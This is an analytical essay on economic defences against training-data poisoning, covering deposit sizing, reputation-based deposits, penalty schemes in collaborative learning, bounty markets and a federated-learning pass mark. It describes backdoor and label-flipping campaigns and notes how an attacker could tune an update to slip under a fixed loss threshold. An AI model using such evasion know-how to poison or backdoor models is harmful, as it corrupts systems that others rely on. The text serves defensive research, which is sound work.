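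Chiang (2019), of the simulation company Gauntlet, modelled five years of trading on Computable, a planned market where people sell access to data. Four fifths of the sellers sought profit and the rest were altruistic. The runs compared ways of splitting fees and pricing tokens, and the market failed when sellers received too large or too small a share. The simulation is of little help here because none of the sellers poisoned data and it did not track the accuracy of models trained on the data.

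A better template for testing deterrence comes from Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, who simulated 100 agents that could choose between honesty and cheating. The agents do computing jobs for pay, and cheating saves them part of the cost. Each agent keeps a running estimate of what honesty and cheating have earned it, usually picks the better one and sometimes tries one at random. After 500 rounds, the share of honest choices depended heavily on the rules:

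| Rules | Honest choices |
|---|---|
| No checks, deposits or reputation | 1.2% |
| Checks on 10% of jobs, with forfeiture | 89.1% |
| The same, plus lower future earnings for agents caught cheating | 95.7% |
| Checks on every job, with forfeiture | 98.8% |

The first row is the control that the poisoning studies lack. By the last round, the agents were still choosing at random about 2.4% of the time, and half of those choices would be honest. Random choices alone would therefore produce the 1.2% honesty rate, so practically every agent had learned to cheat. With checks and forfeiture, most of them learned not to. Harris's bad agent could never show deterrence in this sense.

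Shi and colleagues also tested 2,400 combinations of deposit size and checking rate, drawing 1,000 sets of costs for each. A similar parameter sweep would be useful for deposit, refund and take. When about 10% of jobs were checked, honesty was the better choice in roughly 15% of cases with a deposit of three times the payment for a job, and in about 96% with a deposit of seven times the payment. When fewer than 5% of jobs were checked, even a deposit of 15 times the payment was not enough to raise that share to 99%.

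These agents cheat to save money, though, and a check that catches them is always right. In data poisoning, a saboteur may gain from the damage itself, and the check can be wrong, as when a model that classifies film reviews rejects many correct labels. Shi and colleagues measured how often agents cheated but did not train a shared model on the results. A comparable test of data poisoning would give attackers an outside gain, let them stop when it no longer covered their losses, and measure the model's accuracy with and without deposits.

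## How large must a deposit be to deter poisoning?

A deposit must be large enough that a poisoner expects to lose more from rejected data than to gain from accepted data. It must also be small enough that honest contributors, who sometimes lose deposits too, still expect to profit. If the judge misses too much poison or rejects too much honest data, the minimum deposit exceeds the maximum, so no deposit meets both conditions.

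### The smallest deposit that deters

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. For someone who cares only about average returns, an offence is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

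For a deposit d, let p be the detection probability, v the reward for an accepted item, and B the attacker's outside gain from each accepted item. An attacker who submits a poisoned item gains v + B with probability 1 − p and loses d with probability p. The attack loses money on average if p × d is greater than (1 − p)(v + B), so the deposit must satisfy:

d > (1 − p)(v + B) / p

*ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) derives the same condition, with a single figure for the whole gain, for companies that post deposits against false entries in supply-chain records.

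Suppose the scheme pays 10 for an accepted item and the attacker gains another 40 from the damage. If the judge catches 90% of the poison, any deposit above 5.6 makes the attack unprofitable. The deposit must exceed 50 if the judge catches half, and 200 if it catches only 20%. These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented for illustration.

For someone who wants only the reward, B is zero and the minimum at 20% detection falls from 200 to 40.

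### The largest deposit honest contributors will accept

Becker points out that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society could save on policing by catching very few of them and fining those few heavily. A deposit scheme can't rely on very large deposits to make up for rare detection, because every honest contributor has to lock up the same amount, whereas only convicted offenders pay a fine. Some honest contributors will also lose their deposits by mistake.

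Let c be the cost of the effort that goes into an honest contribution, e the false rejection rate, and k the cost of locking up one unit of money for the waiting time. An honest contributor expects to earn (1 − e)v in rewards, lose e × d in forfeited deposits, and spend c + k × d on effort and locked money. Contributing is worthwhile only if:

d ≤ ((1 − e)v − c) / (e + k)

With a reward of 10, an effort cost of 2 and a capital cost of 0.01, the largest acceptable deposit is 260 if the judge wrongly rejects 2% of honest data and 125 if it wrongly rejects 5%.

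| Detection probability | Minimum deposit | Workable with 2% false rejections (maximum 260)? | Workable with 5% false rejections (maximum 125)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 200 | Yes | No |
| 10% | 450 | No | No |

No deposit works when the poison is subtle and the judge is noisy. For a deposit to work in this example, the judge must catch at least 16% of the poison if it wrongly rejects 2% of honest data, and at least 29% if it wrongly rejects 5%.

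False rejections usually matter more than the cost of locking up money. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere gives up only about 0.1% of a deposit in a week, so a capital cost of 0.01 corresponds to a wait of about ten weeks. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of honest data, cutting the wait to one week raises the maximum deposit only from 125 to 147. Keeping the ten-week wait but reducing false rejections to 2% would more than double the maximum.

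A higher reward can also help. It makes poisoning more attractive, which raises the minimum deposit needed to deter it, but it usually raises the maximum deposit that honest contributors will accept by more. With 20% detection and 5% false rejections, raising the reward from 10 to 17 brings the minimum to 228 and the maximum to about 236, leaving a narrow workable range. The sponsor then pays 70% more for every accepted item. With 10% detection, the reward would have to be about 58, more than the attacker's outside gain. If the detection probability is no higher than the false rejection rate, no reward is large enough.

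Under the deposit, refund and take scheme, v is zero unless somebody forfeits a deposit. When v is zero, the formula for the maximum deposit gives a negative number, so no deposit makes contributing worthwhile for someone who doesn't value a better model.

When the model is the judge, its accuracy affects both the minimum and maximum deposit. Harris's naive Bayes classifier, at 83% accuracy, would reject about 83% of flipped labels and 17% of correct ones. If a sponsor pays a reward of 10 and the other figures stay the same, the deposit can be from about 10 to 35. At 70% accuracy, the minimum is about 21 and the maximum about 16. No deposit works below an accuracy of around 73%, so deposits may be unable to protect a model that has already deteriorated.

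### Damage that a rejection doesn't undo

The formula for the minimum deposit assumes that an attacker gains nothing from rejected data. In Becker's version, convicted offenders pay the penalty but keep the gain. In a later version, which FindLaw describes, they also lose the gain, as in the formula above.

Which version applies depends on when the model learns. If a filter rejects the data before training, the attacker gains nothing from it. In deposit, refund and take, where the model learns first, a spammer may have delivered his messages before losing the deposit. Cochinescu makes the same point about counterfeit parts that a customer has already installed, and recommends planning for the case in which the cheater keeps the gain. If the attacker keeps B but still loses the reward, the minimum becomes:

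d > ((1 − p)v + B) / p

Letting data into the model before it passes the check raises the minimum deposit in the example from 5.6 to about 46 at 90% detection. At 20% detection, the minimum rises only from 200 to 240, because most of the poison would get through anyway. Keeping data out until it passes the check therefore reduces the necessary deposit proportionally more when the judge is good.

The deposit also has to be based on the lowest detection probability for any kind of poison, rather than the average, because attackers can choose the kind that the judge is worst at catching. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents that do paid work, sizes deposits by the lowest detection probability among the attacks it considers. At its three levels of checking, these probabilities are 0, 0.33 and 0.20. No deposit is large enough when the probability is 0. With a gain of 50, the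 minimum deposit would be about 102 at 0.33 and 200 at 0.20.

### A campaign that needs many accepted items

An attacker often needs many accepted items to do any damage, such as the 250 or so documents in Davies and Gal's backdoor experiments. If a campaign needs m accepted items for a total gain G, the outside gain per item is B = G/m, and the minimum deposit is:

d > (1 − p)(v + G/m) / p

Suppose an attacker would gain 10,000 from a backdoor that takes 250 accepted documents. The gain is 40 per accepted document, as in the earlier example, so at 20% detection the deposit must exceed 200. To get 250 accepted, the attacker has to submit about 313 documents on average and loses about 63 deposits. At a deposit of 200, the lost deposits total 12,500, which equals the 10,000 from the backdoor plus 2,500 in rewards.

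If 25 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, the gain per document would be 400 and the minimum deposit would be 1,640. Even with a judge that caught 90% of poisoned documents, the minimum would rise from 5.6 to about 46. The minimum therefore depends on how many documents the attack needs as well as on how much the attack is worth.

Deposits also require the attacker to have money available. With a deposit of 200 per document, an attacker who submitted 313 documents within one waiting period would have to lock up about 62,500. This could exclude someone who would otherwise profit from the attack.

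A deposit that stops an attacker from starting may not stop one who is nearly finished. With a deposit of 210, each accepted document costs the attacker 42.50 on average after the reward, so the 250 documents needed cost 10,625, which is more than the 10,000 the attacker would gain. But an attacker who misjudged the odds and now needs only 20 more documents has reason to continue, because the deposits already lost are gone either way and the remaining documents cost only 850.

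Several people may also run a poisoning campaign together. Cochinescu shows that each person is easier to deter when the group splits a fixed gain but everyone posts a full deposit. Cochinescu also warns that people who cover for one another may lower the probability of detection, which raises the necessary deposit.

The total gain must include everything the attacker can earn before someone repairs the model. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, analyse a similar problem, in which a committee holds a key that decrypts private transactions and some members could sell it. One sale pays off in every later period while the key works. In their example, access is worth $50,000 per period, and the members discount future money by 5% per period. The penalty must be at least $1 million if the key works forever, but about $185,000 is enough if one leak can expose only four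 periods.

A backdoor in a spam filter that earns the attacker 200 a week brings in 10,400 over a year, but only 800 if the owner retrains the filter on checked data after four weeks. For a campaign of 250 items at 20% detection, retraining at that point cuts the minimum deposit from about 206 to 53. Frequent retraining can therefore make a deposit workable without a better judge.

### Risk aversion and unequal wealth

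The calculations so far assume that everyone cares only about average returns. In Becker's analysis, people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk.

If attackers dislike risk, a smaller deposit is enough to deter them. But honest contributors may dislike risk as well, and a deposit of 125 is a much bigger risk for someone who has 200 than for someone who has 10,000. A common way to model this is to value money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's money is equally bad whatever one starts with. With 5% false rejections and the same costs as before, the limits become:

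| Person's wealth | Largest deposit an honest contributor accepts |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 124 |
| 200 | 94 |
| 100 | 71 |

When the judge catches 20% of the poison, an attacker with the same attitude to risk and a wealth of 250 would give up at a deposit of about 129, while one with a wealth of 10,000 would give up only at about 198. The scheme's designer doesn't know who will attack, so the deposit has to be large enough to deter a rich attacker. Risk aversion therefore lowers the minimum deposit only slightly, but it considerably lowers the maximum for poor contributors.

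In his doctoral thesis, *Security and efficiency of collateral in decentralized finance*, Harz notes that deposits restrict access to people with sufficient funds. When people are contributing training data, this restriction also affects the model. If a speech-recognition project asks for a deposit of 200, it may receive recordings mostly from people who can spare 200, and the model may then recognise their speech better than other people's.

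### Deposits that fall with good conduct

One way to reduce the burden is to lower the deposit for people who have behaved well. *Balance* (Harz, Gudgeon and colleagues, 2019) proposes a system that works in rounds and assigns participants to layers with different deposits. In a test on XCLAIM, a protocol for using one blockchain's currency on another, the system reduced deposits by 10% without making honest behaviour less attractive.

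In a review of the scheme, Sabancilar (2020), in *Paper Review*, describes the rule as:

deposit = starting deposit / (1 + score)

Good conduct moves a participant up a layer and raises the score. If the starting deposit is 200, a score of 1 reduces it to 100 and a score of 3 to 50. A single offence resets the score to zero, so the participant has to post the full deposit again.

The lower deposit deters cheating only if a caught poisoner also loses enough future savings to make up the difference. In the earlier example with 20% detection, a caught poisoner has to lose more than 200 in total. If the deposit is 100, the good record must be worth more than 100. With 2% false rejections, the lower deposit saves an honest contributor 1 in capital costs and 2 in expected forfeitures on each item, or 3 in total. The record is worth that much only to someone who expects to make about 34 more contributions.

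Many attackers don't plan to stay that long. A saboteur could build a good record with harmless data, wait for the deposit to fall, and then submit poison. This is especially easy if contributors can earn refunds by submitting examples the model already classifies correctly. *Balance* is meant to ensure that malicious participants gain nothing extra from cheating after their deposits fall, but Sabancilar's version of its model assumes that anyone who cheats always loses their deposit, and in data poisoning the judge misses some offences.

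The judge also rejects some honest contributions. If a single rejection resets the score, a 2% false rejection rate means that an honest contributor loses a good record after 50 contributions on average. Such a reset makes sense for offences that anyone can prove, but it is harsh when the only evidence is a model's prediction.

Delaying withdrawals can deter some participants from cheating and then leaving. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyzes deposits made by companies that run AI models for others. In its analysis, a company that asks for its money back must wait, and the system can still punish it for earlier cheating during that time. The wait helps only if new evidence can appear before it ends.

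Falling deposits mainly help people who are already active. *Byzantic Privacy Preserving Collateral Reduction for DeFi Protocols*, a student project that Harz supervised, simulated lower deposits for users of three financial services on Ethereum. The most active 10% of users, who made more than 85% of the transactions, would have had their deposits cut by 30% on average. During a crash in the price of ether, the reduction shrank to 3%. Newcomers, who are the most likely to be put off by a deposit, still have to post the full amount.

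### Competitors who gain when other models fail

The outside gain B is usually a guess, but *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies a case in which it can be written down explicitly. Several firms train a shared model while competing for the same customers, so each firm wants an accurate model for itself and inaccurate ones for its rivals.

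In their simplest example, each of N firms has some data and wants to estimate the average of a larger population. The firms send their own averages to a server, which returns the average of all the messages. A firm's reward is:

reward = average squared error of the rivals' estimates − λ × its own squared error

Here λ is a positive number that measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy compared with its rivals' errors. A firm can shift its message or add random noise to it, then subtract its share of the change from the server's answer. This makes its rivals' estimates worse while keeping its own as good as if it had been honest.

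Suppose one of ten firms adds noise with an average squared size of 100. The server divides each message by ten, so the squared error of every rival that relies on the server's answer rises by 100/10², or 1. The cheating firm loses nothing, and adding more noise would benefit it more. Rivals can reduce the harm by relying more on their own data, but noise still hurts them as long as they give the shared answer any weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium with limited manipulation, meaning that whenever manipulation is limited, at least one firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

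The result depends on firms being able to send messages as far from the truth as they like. If firms can add noise only up to a fixed limit, every firm adds the maximum, but collaboration can still help. The errors are then larger than under full cooperation but shrink at the same rate as the number of firms grows.

To discourage manipulation, Dorner and colleagues charge each firm for the distance between its message and the average message:

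penalty = C × (message − average message)²

Each firm's penalty goes to the other firms in equal shares. If every firm is honest, each expects to receive as much as it pays, so the server needs no budget for rewards.

With ten firms, adding noise moves the cheater's message away from the average by 90% of the noise, because the average itself moves by the other 10%. Noise with an average squared size of 100 therefore adds 81C to the cheater's expected penalty. It also adds C to each rival's penalty, and the cheater receives C from the redistribution. The net cost is 80C, while the gain from the rivals' errors is 1, so cheating loses money if C is greater than 1/80. For N firms, the condition is:

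C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

This rule doesn't require estimating a detection probability. If the firm doubles its noise, the gain and the expected penalty both become four times as large, so the same C works for small and large manipulations. A fixed deposit doesn't have this property, because it caps what a cheater can lose. A scheme that collected Dorner and colleagues' penalties from deposits would also have to reject messages so extreme that the penalty exceeded the deposit.

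The scheme assumes that firms value money and model errors on the same scale. Dorner and colleagues also propose a version without money, in which the server sends less accurate answers to firms whose messages look suspicious. They later found a gap in its proof while trying to have a language model translate the results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A firm that relies entirely on its own data isn't harmed by less accurate answers, so it can add unlimited noise. The corrected theorem assumes that no firm relies almost entirely on its own data. The monetary version doesn't need this assumption, so deposits have an advantage against saboteurs who have no use for the model.

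Dorner and colleagues extend the monetary penalty to training over many rounds. They prove that, under assumptions about the shape of the training problem, a large enough C can keep the noise as small as the designer wants. The proof covers random noise whose size the firms choose in advance, but not updates that push a model in a particular direction, as label flipping and backdoors do.

### Tests on handwriting and tweets

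Dorner and colleagues tested the penalties on two standard datasets, FeMNIST (817,851 handwritten characters from 3,597 writers) and a collection of tweets for sentiment analysis. Each writer or Twitter user acted as a separate participant. At each of 10,650 steps, the server averaged the updates of three randomly chosen participants. A third of all participants added noise, while the others were honest.

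The participants' reward was the final model's loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) minus their net penalties. They therefore gained from damage to the model and placed no value on having a good one.

| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 86% | 68% |
| Increase in loss from added noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Penalty constant C | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
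| Amount that about 90% of participants stayed below when all were honest | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With a large enough C, participants earned the most by adding almost no noise. On FeMNIST, even a quarter of the C in the table was enough to make noise level 9 unprofitable. The Twitter data needed larger penalties because noise did more damage there. The cost to honest participants was also higher on the Twitter data, at 0.034. This is more than two fifths of the gain from noise level 5, while the FeMNIST cost is about a seventh of the gain from noise level 9.

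These tests come closer to measuring deterrence than Harris's simulations do, because they include an outside gain and compare what different choices would earn. However, Dorner and colleagues fixed the noise at several levels and calculated the reward for each, rather than having the simulated participants choose. The results show that honesty would earn more, but not that real competitors would recognise this and act on it.

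In another test, the server used the median of the updates, which limits the influence of extreme values. Participants could still do as much damage by adding more noise, so only the penalties made manipulation unprofitable.

The penalty is hardest on honest participants with unusual data. If most participating hospitals treat adults, a children's hospital will send updates that differ from the average and will tend to pay the others. The payments cancel on average only if all participants draw their data in the same way and can't tell beforehand that theirs will be unusual. Dorner and colleagues warn that participants who expect to be outliers may stay away, although a model may especially need their data. They recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the scheme with firms rather than individuals. They also warn that a large group of colluding participants could reduce its penalties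 by shifting the average towards its own messages.

### Paying less for fabricated data

More recent work tries to make invented data unprofitable by changing the reward. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) bases payments on a type of statistical comparison used to test whether two samples come from the same source. This makes truthful reporting an exact or approximate equilibrium without restrictive assumptions about how the data is distributed or how people might falsify it. As with Dorner and colleagues' penalty, though, honesty is only guaranteed to be a participant's best or nearly best strategy when the other participants are honest.

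*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) values contributions with a test set that contributors can't see, so that they don't profit from submitting duplicates or adding noise. The paper has to relax its guarantees if the organiser lacks a test set or has a limited budget for rewards. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) also uses a verification step to make attacks unprofitable.

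Such rewards can lower the necessary deposit when contributors want only the payment. In the earlier example with 20% detection, halving what accepted fabricated data earns, from 10 to 5, would reduce the minimum deposit from 40 to 20. For a saboteur with an outside gain of 40, it would reduce the deposit only from 200 to 180.

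## What changes when a trusted test set judges the contributions?

With a trusted test set, a scheme can pay contributors for how much they improve a model and charge them for how much they damage it. Attackers can no longer get poisoned data accepted by first corrupting the model that checks it, and honest contributors don't have to outnumber them. But someone has to supply correct labels, keep most of them secret and replace them when they go out of date. The scheme also can't charge for damage that the test set doesn't measure.

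### From a prize to a series of bets

The idea comes from Abernethy and Frongillo's *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (2011). They were responding to the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve the company's predictions of film ratings by 10%. A 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and a 20% improvement earned no more than a 10% one. Teams also had good reason to hide their methods from one another.

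Under their alternative, an organiser publishes a model that anyone can change by betting on the change. When betting closes, the organiser reveals the test data and settles every bet:

profit = L(model before the change) − L(model after the change)

L is the model's loss on the test data. Abernethy and Frongillo prove that someone who knows how the test data is distributed maximises their expected profit by choosing the model with the lowest expected loss.

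Participants who make the model worse owe money, so they have to deposit enough in advance to cover their largest possible loss. In an example with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, the required deposit is proportional to how far the participant moves the weights. Abernethy and Frongillo also suggest giving early participants vouchers if they are reluctant to risk their own money. That would weaken the defence against sabotage, because a saboteur with a voucher would lose the organiser's money instead of their own.

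The participants' profits add up to the total improvement, since each participant starts from the loss that the previous one left. The organiser never pays for more improvement than it gets, and it collects money if the participants make the model worse overall. Suppose every 0.01 of loss costs a company $100, and the company pays for improvements at the same rate. If the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the worse predictions cost the company $1,500, which it collects from the participants. Abernethy and Frongillo compare this to an insurance policy. But at that rate the company also pays out everything it gains from a better model, so they recommend a lower rate.

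*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that this contest is strategically identical to a prediction market, in which people bet on future events. So here too, the payment rules give people a reason to be truthful only if they have no other interest in the result. A saboteur who gains from outside the contest does have another interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls the assumption that people have no such interest "patently false" in many real uses, and *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) also notes that standard prediction markets don't handle competing incentives.

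### Selling single examples

Most people who could help improve a model have data rather than better weights. *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data* (Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, 2015) extended the idea to them. A contributor submits an example, and the market turns it into a bet by taking one small step of an ordinary training algorithm on it.

A contributor makes a profit on average if the example comes from the same source as the test data, the model has not already learned from it, and the training step is small enough. An individual contributor can still lose money, because a single step may happen to raise the loss on the test data. The organiser's losses have a fixed limit. For logistic regression starting from zero weights, that limit is log 2, or about 0.69 units, however many people take part.

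Waggoner and colleagues also designed a version that adds noise to the published predictions so that nobody can work out what a particular person contributed. Such private markets could require an unlimited subsidy, and *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) addresses this problem.

### The bounty scheme

Harris and Waggoner adapted these markets for smart contracts. Their scheme needs a provider, such as a university or company, to supply a test set and a bounty of B units of money.

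1. Commitment: the provider deposits the bounty, chooses the loss function and splits the test set into 100 equal parts. The provider publishes a hash of each part, which is a short code computed from the data. Any change to the data would change its hash, but nobody can read the data from the hash. The contract picks ten parts at random, and the provider has to reveal them.
2. Participation: each contributor stakes one unit and submits data, and the model learns from it straight away.
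3. Reward: the provider reveals the other 90 parts. The contract checks them against their hashes and uses them to calculate the payments.

In one payment round, a contributor receives L(previous model) − L(new model), where L is the loss. The contract limits the loss to between 0 and 1, so the stake of one unit always covers the worst possible result.

One round pays out at most one unit in total, which is little reward for building a useful model. Under Abernethy and Frongillo's rules, a bounty of B would require every contributor to stake B. Harris and Waggoner consider this infeasible, so they keep the stake at one unit and repeat the calculation B times. Anyone whose balance falls below one unit drops out before the next round.

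Unlike deposit, refund and take, the scheme can pay honest contributors even when nobody submits bad data, as Microsoft points out.

### An attack in the middle of the sequence

Suppose the model starts with a loss of 0.40. An honest contributor lowers it to 0.30, an attacker raises it to 0.55, and another honest contributor lowers it to 0.25. With a bounty of 10, the payments are:

| | Loss afterwards | Round 1 | Each of rounds 2 to 10 | Total |
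|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contributor | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| Attacker | 0.55 | −0.25 | Dropped out | −0.25 |
| Last contributor | 0.25 | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| All three | | +0.15 | +0.15 | +1.50 |

Each round pays out 0.15, the total improvement from 0.40 to 0.25. In the first round, the attacker pays for most of the last contributor's reward. From the second round on, the contract compares the last contributor's model with the first contributor's, so the reward falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

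The attacker's balance is 0.75 units after the first round, too little to continue, so the attacker loses 0.25 units whether the bounty is 10 or 10,000. With a bounty of 10,000, the first contributor would earn 1,000 units and the last about 500. A larger bounty therefore attracts more honest work without increasing the penalty for sabotage. If every contributor had to stake 10 units for the bounty of 10, as in the original market, the attacker would lose 2.50 units.

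If a unit is $100, the attack costs $25. To deter a saboteur who gains $1,000 from it, a unit would have to be worth more than $4,000, and every honest contributor would have to stake the same amount. Harris and Waggoner mention that contributors could be allowed to stake more than one unit to cover further losses, but no attacker would choose to.

### Repairs and second accounts

People have a much stronger reason to repair damage under the bounty scheme than under deposit, refund and take, because the last contributor earns 0.30 in the first round instead of just a refund. That reward might seem to encourage people to break the model and then collect payment for fixing it.

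A participant can't earn more by damaging the model with one account and repairing it with another, because the first account's penalty cancels the second's extra reward. Suppose the first account raises the loss from 0.30 to 0.55 and the second lowers it to 0.25. The accounts receive −0.25 and +0.30 in the first round, and the second account earns 0.05 in each of the other nine. The total is 0.50, the same as the participant would have earned by lowering the loss from 0.30 to 0.25 directly. Using two accounts is also riskier, because somebody else may repair the model first and collect the 0.30.

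### Innocent contributors who follow an attacker

When the payments repeat, a contributor who repairs only part of the damage can lose money. Suppose the last contributor in the example lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.35 instead of 0.25. This earns 0.20 in the first round. After the attacker drops out, the contract compares 0.35 with the first contributor's 0.30, so the last contributor loses 0.05 in every round. After six rounds the last contributor's balance is 0.95, which is a net loss even though they removed most of the damage.

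In a comment in *Implement Prediction Market IM*, the simulation code for the bounty scheme, Harris (2019) writes that the paper implies training the model only once. Contributors would then bear the effects of bad data submitted before theirs. The code therefore retrains the model from its starting point each time someone drops out, leaving out that person's data. Harris notes that this may need too much computation for Ethereum.

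The code is also harsher than the published rules. It calculates how many rounds the worst contributor's stake will last and applies all of those rounds before removing that contributor. The attacker in the example would stay for four rounds and lose the entire stake.

This takes a long time, though, if a contribution does very little harm. A single example that lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points takes 10,000 rounds to use up a stake of one unit. Harris's test of the code had a bounty of 100,000 units.

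### The simulation of the bounty scheme

Microsoft simulated the bounty scheme with a perceptron and about 8,000 film reviews. Accuracy improved, contributors of good data made a profit, and contributors of bad data lost their funds. A month before Microsoft published this result, Harris added code that retrains the model without bad contributors' data. If Microsoft used that code, filtering alone could have improved accuracy, even if the stakes deterred no one. Microsoft didn't report a run with the filter but without the stakes.

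Transaction fees also make it expensive to pay for examples one at a time. Suppose 8,000 reviews lower the loss by 0.15 in total, so the scheme pays out 15% of the bounty. At Microsoft's July 2019 price of about 25 cents per update, contributors would pay $2,000 in fees, so the bounty would have to exceed $13,333 for them to profit on average. The other 85%, more than $11,333, would stay locked in the contract forever.

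### Providers who cheat

Harris and Waggoner lock up the unspent money because a provider who got it back could save money by choosing a test set on which nobody could do well. Giving it to a charity would also allow manipulation, because the provider might have an arrangement with the charity. A provider therefore has to treat the whole bounty as spent and should take part only if the trained model is worth that much.

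A provider could also cheat by secretly putting wrong labels in the test set and then submitting matching data from an anonymous account. The provider would recover much of the bounty and also take stakes from honest contributors, whose correct data would raise the loss. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies a similar problem in which people trade in a market and then take part in the vote that settles it.

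The ten revealed parts are meant to expose this kind of fraud before anyone stakes money. If 30 of the 100 parts contain wrong labels, the chance that none of them is revealed is only about 2%. If ten parts do, the chance is about 33%, but the provider can then distort only a ninth of the data that determines the payments. The defence depends on contributors inspecting the revealed data and recognising the errors, which are easy to spot in pictures of digits but much harder in medical scans.

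Contributors also depend on the provider to reveal the remaining parts. If the provider doesn't, the procedure stops, and Harris and Waggoner don't specify what happens to the contributors' stakes.

### A pass mark for model updates

In federated learning, the server can test each participant's updated model before merging it into the shared one. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, by Commey and colleagues, the server tests each update on 200 private examples. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the participant 10 and includes the update in the average. Otherwise it discards the update and pays nothing. Taking part costs each participant 2 in effort, and there is no deposit.

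Commey and colleagues tested this with 100 participants over 40 rounds of training on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). Each participant's data had a different mix of classes. The attackers shifted every label to the next class, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0.

They compared the pass mark with two other ways of combining updates. FedAvg averages all of them, while Krum picks the single update that is closest to its nearest neighbours. The final accuracies were:

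| Dataset | Attackers | FedAvg | Krum | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

The pass mark is only one or two percentage points better than simple averaging when 30% of participants attack, but much better when half do.

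Krum's 0.3% accuracy on FashionMNIST is far below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, though Commey and colleagues describe it as near-random. The model has probably learned the attackers' shifted labels, which would happen if Krum picked an attacker's update. Krum only compares updates with one another, so it can't identify which of two equally large groups is honest. A server can do so by testing the updates on 200 correctly labelled examples, even though that would be far too few to train a good model.

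### Two theorems and a missing term

Commey and colleagues prove two results about payments. The first is that honest participation is profitable if the reward multiplied by an update's chance of passing the test is greater than the cost of participating. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, honest updates need to pass more than 20% of the time. In the experiments, honest participants made an average profit of 7.56 to 7.79 per round out of a possible 8, which implies that the server rejected about 2% to 4% of their updates.

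The second result is that poisoning loses money. If a poisoned update passes with probability q, the attacker's expected profit is:

10q − 2

Commey and colleagues argue that q is close to zero for label flipping, so an attacker loses about 2 per attempt and would do better to stay out or contribute honestly.

This proof leaves out the outside gain. Suppose 5% of poisoned updates pass, and each one that does is worth another 40 to the attacker. The expected profit is then:

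0.05 × (10 + 40) − 2 = 0.50

Attacking is now better than staying out. It is still worse than participating honestly, which earns nearly 8, but a saboteur with two accounts can attack with one and participate honestly with the other.

A deposit of 1 would cost the attacker another 0.95 on average, turning the profit of 0.50 into a loss of 0.45. If a successful update were worth 400 instead of 40, the deposit would have to be about 20 to deter the attack. Deposits of this size are practical because the test set catches 95% of the poison in this example and rejects few honest updates.

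### How demanding a loss of 2.5 is

The chance that poison passes depends on the pass mark, and 2.5 may be very lenient. Commey and colleagues don't name their loss function, but image classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A model that does no better than guessing, and gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, has a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.30. If the server uses cross-entropy, that model passes and its owner collects the reward.

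A model can pass while being wrong every time. For example, a model that always gives 9% probability to the correct class and 91% to the next one never predicts the correct class, but its loss is about 2.41, which is low enough to pass. The attackers in the experiment presumably failed because they trained normally on the shifted labels, which made their models very confident in wrong answers. An attacker who knew the pass mark could keep the model's confidence low enough to pass. The experiment didn't test how much damage such an update would do after averaging.

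A fixed pass mark also rewards participants who do no training. Once the shared model is good enough to pass the test, a participant can return it unchanged and receive 10 without paying for training, while an honest participant makes a profit of 8. The bounty scheme pays only for improvement, so an unchanged model earns nothing.

The server could prevent some of this by lowering the pass mark as the shared model improves. The pass mark can't be too strict, though, because honest participants with unusual data often produce updates that do badly on a general test set. Commey and colleagues leave adaptive pass marks to future work.

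### What the attackers in the experiment could decide

Like Harris's bad agent, the simulated attackers keep attacking however much they lose, so the accuracies in the table would be the same if the reward were zero. The accuracies show that the server can filter out label flipping with 200 trusted examples, but only the second theorem supports the claim of deterrence.

The reported budget doesn't add much evidence either. With 50% attackers, the server can pay the 50 honest participants at most 20,000 over 40 rounds, but the paper gives a total of about 31,200, which it describes as both server revenue and expenditure. This total matches the average honest profit multiplied by 100 participants and 40 rounds, as though nobody were an attacker, so it can't show what the server spent or whether any attackers were paid.

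### Who calculates the scores

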